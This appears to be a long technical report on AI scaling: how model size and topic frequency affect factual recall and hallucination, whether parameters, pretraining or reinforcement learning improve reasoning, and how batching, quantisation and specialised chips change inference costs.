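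Sturgeon and Chan found a flat time trend even under the old scoring, which favours cautious models because it deducted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for a refusal. This counts against the possibility that newer models know more but hide it by refusing more often. When they adjusted for each developer and each model family, the trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero. The link between size and score also held up in their checks, as did the advantage of total over active parameters in predicting score. They thought the R² figures exaggerated that advantage, though, because the active counts lie too close together for a good fit.

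They disagreed with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, since Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover recall of rare facts. Their objection seems right. The flat trend sets a limit on what the law covers, and the evidence for that limit is fairly strong. One important gap is that the hardest questions are nearly all about institutions, places and computer scientists, a narrow part of human knowledge.

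### Common topics and rare ones

How often a fact appears in training text matters as well as the model's size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each reference was real and its details correct, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. To estimate how common a topic is in training text, the team counted the scholarly works about it. Their fit to 16 dense models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters was

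quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Increasing the parameters tenfold raises the result as much as increasing the number of works on the topic about 1,600-fold.

Climate change has about 1.2 million works and school dropout prevention in rural areas has 32. The formula predicts that a 15-billion-parameter model will score 0.34 on climate change and 0.06 on rural dropout prevention, while a 405-billion-parameter model will score 0.81 and 0.35. The large model would be about as reliable on the rare topic as the small one is on the common topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but still scored only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention.

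The references that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book listed under different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics.

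Size and topic together explain only 60% of the variation, and models of equal size from different developers can differ considerably. The study covers only English-language references, which are better documented than most facts. One of its authors co-founded the service that checked the references, though the other four independently tested the service's accuracy.

Li's results suggest that a model's recall of a fact depends on how often that particular fact appears in text. For the best-known places and institutions in his test, models recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. People often mention a famous bridge but rarely say when it opened.

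### Knowing and guessing

A model that lacks a fact can say so or make up an answer, and a plain accuracy score counts both as failures. Artificial Analysis built its AA-Omniscience test to separate them, arguing that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to train models that always attempt a reply (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test therefore reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate, which DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

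Suppose a large model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 45 wrong and declines to answer 5. Its net score (right minus wrong) is 5. A small model that answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72 has a net score of 12. The small model's answers are more trustworthy even though it knows less.

Hallucination rates vary widely among the strongest models. Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% by late 2026, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at 51% in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that its accuracy did not fall. Drops this large from one model to the next suggest that developers can train a model to guess less without first giving it more knowledge.

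Very small models can have low hallucination rates too. LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, and an earlier Artificial Analysis list put MiniCPM5-1B at 1%. Rates this low don't show how much a model knows, because it can reach them by declining to answer almost every question. In Li's test, Google's smaller Gemma models guessed on 89 to 97% of the hard questions they couldn't answer, while OpenAI's small GPT-5 models guessed on 3 to 4%. The largest developers' best models are still the most accurate, and the highest score on AA-Omniscience was 79%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

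Error rates also depend on the type of question. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of Li's questions about founding years but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Any four-digit number looks like a plausible year, so a model that doesn't refuse can easily give a convincing wrong answer.

### Looking facts up

The main counterargument is that a small model doesn't need to remember obscure facts, because it can look them up. In retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The facts then take up cheap storage instead of parameters. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 gigabytes of plain text at six bytes a word, which fits on a phone. Finding an answer in a passage is also a skill, and small models have gained skills rather than factual knowledge.

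Li cites 2023 work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that models could not recall. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest topics because adding parameters would be very expensive. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, still some twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But neither Li nor Smith's team gave the models a search tool, so their results are stronger evidence that small models need retrieval than that they use it well.

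A model that guesses on 90% of the questions it can't answer may not recognise when it needs to search, so low guessing rates are especially valuable in small models. A model that declines almost everything, as MiniCPM5-1B seems to, would search even for things it knows.

A small model then has to find the right document, which is harder when it misremembers what to look for. Smith and colleagues checked references with a service that searches several scholarly databases. Compared with human reviewers, the service was wrong in 17 of 301 ratings. Each time, it had failed to confirm a real paper because the reference contained a mistake, such as a wrong year or a garbled title. A small model that half remembers a source would send searches with similar mistakes.

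Judging search results can be just as difficult. There are places called Cape Simpson in Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica, and a search for the name alone can return any of them. The source may also be wrong. Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against the web and confirmed about 95% of founding years but only 25% of company headquarters. The headquarters entries that failed were often out of date. A model with little background knowledge is less likely to notice that an entry looks wrong.

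Finally, the model has to use what it found, and the evidence on how well small models do this is indirect. The most heavily weighted test in Artificial Analysis' main index supplies the facts in project files. Small models score far below leading models on that index, though some of the gap may come from its other eight tests.

These failures compound. If a model finds the right document 90% of the time, recognises it 90% of the time and reads it correctly 95% of the time, it answers 77% of questions correctly. For questions that need two such facts, it is right only 59% of the time. Large models can search too, and have more knowledge to guide their searches, so retrieval should narrow the gap in factual accuracy without closing it.

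Retrieval also gives a model more tokens to process. Reading 10,000 tokens of search results takes MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B about 5.5 × 10¹³ operations, as many as a model with 50 billion active parameters uses to write 550 tokens. If the larger model can answer a short factual question without retrieval, using the small model with retrieval may save no computation.

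## Does scale alone produce better reasoning?

Larger models hold more facts, but researchers disagree about whether size also makes them reason better, partly because people use "scale" to mean four different things: giving a model more parameters, pretraining it on more text, spending more computation on reinforcement learning, or letting the finished model compute for longer on each question.

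Few people doubt that test-time compute improves reasoning. They disagree much more about whether adding parameters and pretraining text does, because pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token. The debate about reinforcement learning is mostly about cost. Someone who thinks scaling has stalled and someone who thinks it works as well as ever can both be right, if the first means pretraining and the second means reinforcement learning.

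### The case for computation

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. For example, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode what people understand about the game. General methods also won in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

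Sutton's essay supports large language models less than people often assume. He says that two methods, search and learning, can scale without limit, but he never claims that enlarging a network is enough. He wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model pretrained on human writing looks more like the second kind. In 2025 he and David Silver argued for an "era of experience", in which systems learn from the results of their own actions.

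Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper with Kaplan. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that, other things being equal, larger training runs give smoothly better results across many cognitive tasks. He added that what developers scale changes from time to time. It was mainly pretraining until 2023, and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning became a new focus in 2024.

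Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case for scale. Epoch AI accepts that algorithms and data matter, but thinks they matter mainly because they let developers use more computation. On this view, the most valuable algorithms are general ones that keep working as computation grows, and reasoning models can use computation to generate their own attempts at problems, which become training data. Reasoning models also fit this view because reinforcement learning on chains of thought began to work only once the underlying models were large enough.

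This defence is hard to test, because if every new method that benefits from more computation counts as a success for computation, almost nothing could be evidence against the theory. Epoch AI does name some uncertainties, including whether human-level AI would need new algorithms and how much more scaling it would take.

### Three kinds of doubt

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, has made the most influential objection to scaling from inside the field. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.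 He therefore saw the field returning to research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement-learning exercises to look like the tests they want their models to do well on.

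Sutskever was not arguing against large computers. In July 2026 his company made a deal with Nvidia that will raise its computing power about tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). He said the company now had research "worthy of scaling up". It had not released a notable model or paper by then, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the research was as good as he thought.

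Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, has a more basic objection. He argues that a system that writes one token after another is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model made an error on one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. Reasoning models have since made this argument look weak. VibeThinker-3B, whose training allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, scored 91% on a maths contest. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reinforcement learning rewards models that notice mistakes and go back. Success in mathematics doesn't address LeCun's other argument, that text alone teaches too little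 about the physical world.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since well before ChatGPT that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he claimed that recent gains came largely from giving models symbolic tools, such as the ability to run programs. He has a point, but VibeThinker and other small reasoning models improved greatly on contest problems through training, so tools can't be the whole explanation.

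### GPT-4.5 as a test case

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI had used the extra computation for pretraining and had not trained the model to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-4o, in mathematics and science and made fewer factual errors, which fits the pattern that larger models know more. But on contest mathematics it scored far below o3-mini, a smaller and far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

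GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run did improve its mathematics, but by much less than reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's. This doesn't prove that pretraining had hit a wall, as many people concluded. The comparison also changes both size and training method. To isolate the effect of GPT-4.5's size, OpenAI would have had to give GPT-4.5 and a smaller model the same reinforcement learning, and its launch results include no such pair. OpenAI expected the two kinds of scaling to complement each other.

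Limite's jump from 17% to 94% on AIME 2026 is cleaner evidence about post-training, the training that follows pretraining, because the model's size stayed the same. On contest problems, post-training can therefore matter far more than adding parameters.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Until 2025, developers had no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that its progress followed an S-shaped curve:

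R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of computation, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which it has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, about what the team measured for its best recipe, the model makes 50% of the gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that, 94% at four times and only 98% at eight times.

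The curve the team fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of its longest run still matched the model's results at 100,000. A developer can therefore try several recipes cheaply and estimate which will do best with a large budget.

The ceiling A depends on the training recipe, so with a poor recipe, extra computation only brings a model closer to a low ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. Some methods that led with little computation fell behind with more.

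### What a tenfold increase buys

*How Well Does RL Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to examine how much improvement developers get for their money. When o1 used 100 times as much computation to answer, its score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. On these charts, each tenfold increase in computation for answering adds roughly 30 points, while each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds roughly 16.

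The score on o3's chart rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, again about 16 points for each factor of ten. Ord concluded that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as 100 times as much computation per answer. He combined this with estimates that 100 times as much pretraining gives the same improvement as 1,000 times as much computation per answer. On those figures, matching the improvement between earlier GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

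At first, developers could still improve models with little extra computation by scaling up reinforcement learning, because they had been using so little for it. The table follows Ord's example, in which reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computation used for pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the row above |
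|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that moving down one row improves the model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. Moving from the first row to the second adds only 9% to the cost of training. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord expected cheap gains from reinforcement learning to end after perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5.

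His figures are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from one axis of the o1 charts, and nearly all the training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test. He also treats the return on reinforcement learning as fixed, but Khatri and colleagues found that better training recipes raise it, and it also depends on the pretrained model.

### Does a larger base model learn more?

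If the same reinforcement learning does more for a large model than for a small one, then size helps reasoning after all, though indirectly. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have the same design in sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave every model the same kind of training on mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems it got wrong, L. It fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes:

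log L = −k × log C + E

A higher k means that the model learns faster from each increase in computation C. If k were 0.1, ten times the computation would cut the errors by 21%. The team found that k rises with the number of parameters N but levels off:

k = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

N₀ is the number of parameters at which a model learns at half the maximum rate, K_max. A model four times that size learns at 80% of the maximum, and one nine times that size at 90%. Gains in learning speed slowed clearly beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because each training step used less compute, so it could take more steps. Meta's Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

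Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the models' scores on other mathematics tests, both easier and harder, but hardly changed their scores in programming and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. This supports Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, at least for training on a single subject.

Khatri and colleagues saw an even bigger advantage when they moved from their 8-billion-parameter model to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. Scout passed the smaller model's best result after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. But Meta had pretrained the two models differently, so size may not explain the whole advantage.

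*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* comes closest to separating the causes. Its team used chess, where they could control all of the training text. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then taught them to write out possible lines of play before moving. Reinforcement learning followed, on puzzles that earned a reward only if every move was right. The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on models of four sizes and summed up the results as

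score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term sets how high the model scores, and g sets how much each further tenfold increase adds.

With enough reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final score with a rank correlation of 0.99. Models also improved faster if they had seen more text, and g depended more on the number of tokens than on the number of parameters. Small models can benefit from both effects, because developers can train them on more text, which also lowers their loss. A test with a one-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

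Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try, but it barely changed the share of puzzles that the larger models solved at least once in 16 tries. More pretraining was often the better way to raise that share. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose good moves it already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the chance of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The models became better at considering many candidate moves but hardly better at looking further ahead.

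The best share of the computing budget to use for reinforcement learning depended on the budget's size. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Starting reinforcement learning too early, on a weakly pretrained model, wasted computation.

That may explain why DeepSeek initially failed to improve a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, when the same approach worked on its 671-billion-parameter one. This fits Epoch AI's view that a model must reach a certain scale before reinforcement learning can help. But VibeThinker-1.5B later did very well with reinforcement learning after extra training in mathematics. A small model can apparently reach the necessary starting point through better data, at least in mathematics, though that data often comes from larger models.

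### Do abilities appear suddenly?

An older version of the debate concerned abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which small models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. If these jumps were real, nobody could predict from small models what a larger one would be able to do.

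Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. If an answer has n tokens and counts only when all of them are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores pⁿ. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
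|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first column improves gradually, while the second appears to jump. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

This settled less than it seemed to. Partial credit lets researchers see progress coming, but a user who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95% right, so the jump is real for that user. Researchers have since put more effort into predicting scores from smoother measures, as in the densing law's conversion from loss to score and the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues.

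Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that more scale tends to bring predictable improvement on a task once models start to make substantial progress on it, but that nobody can predict when that progress will start. Its example of a task that showed little improvement with scale was proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help, but that example was out of date within about a year.

### What the models of 2026 can do

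In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. The LessWrong writer djbinder found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

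Progress on long tasks was just as quick. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours on METR's largely software-based tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

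These results rule out the simplest sceptical view, that systems built on predicting text can't do serious reasoning. They also came after the date when Ord expected reinforcement learning to stop producing gains for little computation. He may still be right about the amount of computation needed, since nobody outside the companies knows how much the new models took to train or run.

The results can't show that scale alone improved reasoning, because developers changed other things at the same time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as R1, but DeepSeek also changed the later training by distilling several specialist models into one. If V4 Pro reasons better than R1, either change could be the reason.

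Less is known about the closed models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3, and a similar one from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Sutskever told Patel that, judging by what people were posting online, companies were by then spending more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He also said Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert describes work at the frontier as "stacking medium to small wins" made possible by better infrastructure, and he sees no sign so far that progress is stalling. If his description is accurate, it may be hard to attribute the gains to any single ingredient.

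### An experiment that could separate the causes

To measure the effect of scale alone, a developer would have to keep the training text, model design and reinforcement-learning recipe the same while independently varying the number of parameters, the number of pretraining tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning. The developer would then test every model with the same number of tokens per question, on problems written after the training data was collected. A second set of runs would measure the contribution of data and methods by replacing a 2023 recipe with a 2026 one while holding computation fixed.

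The chess study did most of the first part at a small scale. *EvoLM* (2025) did something similar with more than 100 language models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and found diminishing returns from both very long pretraining and very long post-training. The models in both studies were far smaller than those that prove new theorems.

A full-size version would be expensive. Pretraining models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each would take about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, before any reinforcement learning. That is roughly four times Ord's figure for pretraining a leading model in 2025. Saving copies of each model during training would avoid separate runs for the shorter token counts, as the chess study did in its mathematics test. The companies that could afford the experiment publish little about how they train their models, so they may already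 know more of the answer than outsiders do.

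## How much do cheaper and specialised chips reduce the cost of running a model?

Part of the cost of running a model is the chip, which has to hold all the parameters in memory, read the active ones for every new token and do the arithmetic with them. The bottleneck can therefore be memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read per second) or arithmetic speed.

When a chip serves one user, its speed is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from an investment firm, gives figures for GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell for most AI work. While a model writes, the GPU does only one or two operations for each byte it reads, although it could do two or three hundred in the same time. This gap has widened over two decades, as peak arithmetic speed rose about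 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth only about 100-fold.

For a single user, this puts a simple upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B uses 2.77 billion active parameters for each token. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.39 gigabytes. A device that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory, roughly what a good laptop manages, can therefore generate at most 72 tokens a second. With a dense 30-billion-parameter model, the same device has to read 15 gigabytes per token and can generate at most 7 tokens a second. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of storing the parameters.

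| Bits per parameter | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B: memory | Speed limit (tokens a second) | Dense 30-billion model: memory | Speed limit (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 GB | 18 | 60 GB | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15 GB | 36 | 30 GB | 3.3 |
| 4 | 7.5 GB | 72 | 15 GB | 6.7 |
| 2.7 | 5.1 GB | 107 | 10.1 GB | 9.9 |

Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip also has to read a cache of intermediate results for the conversation so far. At four bits per parameter, an iPhone would have to read at least 72 gigabytes a second to reach the makers' figure of 52 tokens a second.

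### Sharing a chip among many users

A data centre can get around the bandwidth limit because every user of a model needs the same parameters. In a technique called batching, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to compute the next token in each of many conversations.

Take an illustrative GPU that reads 4 trillion bytes a second, does 1,000 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. A dense model with 70 billion parameters at eight bits fills 70 gigabytes. Reading it takes 17.5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.14. The chip can therefore serve 125 conversations with each reading before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading does:

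conversations per batch = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

The formula doesn't include the model's size because the time to read the model and the time to compute with it both grow in proportion to its size. The next table compares the model with an 8-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, ignoring the caches and the cost of reading users' requests.

| Model | Conversations at once | Chip time per token | Cost per million tokens |
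|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 | 2 ms | $1.67 |
| 8 billion parameters | 125 | 0.016 ms | $0.01 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1 | 17.5 ms | $14.58 |
| 70 billion parameters | 125 | 0.14 ms | $0.12 |

If both models have full batches, the small one is almost nine times cheaper, as expected from its size. But the large model with full batches is 14 times cheaper per token than the small one serving a single user. A company with a popular large model can fill its batches all day, while a business that runs a small model only for its own staff often can't.

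Caches reduce the gain from batching, because each conversation needs its own. If each cache takes 1 gigabyte, a batch of 100 conversations on the 70-billion-parameter model means reading 170 gigabytes for every round of tokens. That takes 42.5 milliseconds, which raises the cost to about 35 cents per million tokens. Each user also gets only 24 tokens a second, compared with 57 for someone who has the chip to themselves. Tom's Hardware, in an article on SemiAnalysis' benchmark, reports that a GPU produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once, but each of them waits longer.

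That benchmark, now called InferenceX, is the best independent source on what different chips cost to use. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, describe it as a continuous test of popular open software for running models on hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model with 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 of output and a required speed of 200 tokens a second for each user. Nvidia's B300 cost $1.41 per million tokens and its older B200 about $2.15. On Nvidia's racks of 72 linked GPUs, the cost was $2.10 with the GB300 and $5.92 with the GB200, which is more than four times the B300's cost. AMD's MI355X could not reach the required speed.

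The ranking could easily change at a different speed or with better software. SemiAnalysis's market report *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) says that large mixture-of-experts models run best on big systems such as the GB300 rack.

Work by AI agents demands more of the hardware. InferenceX has a separate test that imitates recorded coding sessions, as SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains. A main conversation starts others, waits for them and resumes. Each turn includes the whole history so far, so the caches grow large. None of the four systems with results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on this test could generate 200 tokens a second for each user.

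Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how much work the world's chips can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity measured in eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates from memory supply that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

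### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Quantisation eases all three limits, because numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory, are faster to read and, on chips designed for them, are faster to multiply. Developers usually train and publish parameters at 16 bits each. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and four bits only 16.

A common method gives a group of parameters a shared scale and rounds each one to the nearest available value. If the parameters in a group range from −0.8 to 0.7, four bits allow steps of 0.1, so 0.234 becomes 0.2. With eight bits the steps are about 0.006, so the rounding error is at most 0.003.

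Arm, which designs most phone processors, compared three ways of rounding. Direct casting picks the nearest value. GPTQ runs some sample data through the model and chooses the rounding that changes its output least. Quantisation-aware training keeps training the model with the rounding in place so that the parameters adjust to it. Arm used the last method to compress an 11-billion-parameter model that handles images and text to 2.7 bits per parameter, which cut its size from 22 gigabytes to about 3.7. Arm lacked the original training data, so it had the full-precision model write answers about a collection of images and trained the compressed version on those answers, which is a form of distillation.

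The losses depend heavily on the method and the number of bits. *SiLQ* (Modha, 2025) reports minimal loss of accuracy across 20 tasks when IBM's researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Granite and Llama models to work with four-bit parameters and eight-bit caches. The start-up Taalas stored Llama 3.1 8B in a mixture of three-bit and six-bit numbers, which "clearly impacts model quality", according to kaitchup in *Taalas HC1*. The writer had worked for Taalas as a contractor and had little reason to exaggerate the fault.

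Rounding probably harms small models more than large ones, at least when the small models were trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. Such models have less precision to spare. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, going from eight bits to four cut capacity from about 2 bits of fact per parameter to 0.7. A device with 4 gigabytes to spare could hold 4 billion parameters at eight bits or 8 billion at four. By those figures, the eight-bit model would hold about 8 billion bits of fact and the four-bit model 5.6 billion. IBM's result suggests that retraining avoids much of the damage, though a test on 20 tasks may not reveal the loss of rare facts.

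### Chips designed for AI alone

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. These chips can do fewer things than a GPU, but the companies pay manufacturing partners to make them and so avoid Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI compared how much computing power each dollar bought in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia's H100 GPU set to 1.

| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar | Spending in the quarter |
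|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

The TPU looks 2.5 times as good value as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI's comparison overstates its advantage for customers. It uses the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay to have them made. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin. The figures are also for theoretical peak speed, and there is little independent evidence. Google did not take part in the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which chip makers submit results, according to Kim in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

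OpenAI has designed a chip as well, called Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis explains that OpenAI aimed for the most performance per watt because it is short of electricity for its data centres, not money. A chip like that can be worth building even if it doesn't make each token much cheaper.

### Keeping the parameters on the chip

Most AI chips keep parameters in separate memory chips beside the processor. Groq, whose design Nvidia now sells, and Cerebras put the memory on the processor, which makes reading the parameters much faster. *InferBench*, an unsigned analysis from Caballo Compute, puts a Groq chip's memory bandwidth at about 80 trillion bytes a second, twenty times that of the illustrative GPU above.

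On-chip memory takes up expensive silicon, so chips have little of it. The Groq chip has about 230 megabytes. At eight bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 35 such chips and a 70-billion-parameter model about 300. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 3,500 even at four bits. The chips also have to pass results to one another. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. The 2024 version has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, enough for a 40-billion-parameter model at eight bits.

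On-chip memory therefore favours small models, especially dense ones. The idle parameters of a mixture of experts take up ordinary memory on a phone or a GPU, but on a Groq chip they take up the most expensive kind. At eight bits, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B would need about 65 Groq chips, while a dense model with the same 2.77 billion active parameters would need 12.

The customer mainly gets speed. On Llama 3.1 8B, kaitchup gives about 600 tokens a second per user for Groq and 2,000 for Cerebras. At 2,000 tokens a second, a task that takes 84,000 tokens finishes in 42 seconds, which makes long reasoning more bearable. Speed doesn't show that the tokens are cheap, since a chip that serves one user very fast may still serve few users per dollar.

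Taalas went further and built the model's weights into the chip's circuits. According to aicentral, this means the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. Taalas measured its HC1 chip running Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second per user. At that speed, 84,000 tokens take about five seconds. The chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out, though Taalas says customers can still change the length of text the model handles and add small trained adjustments to it.

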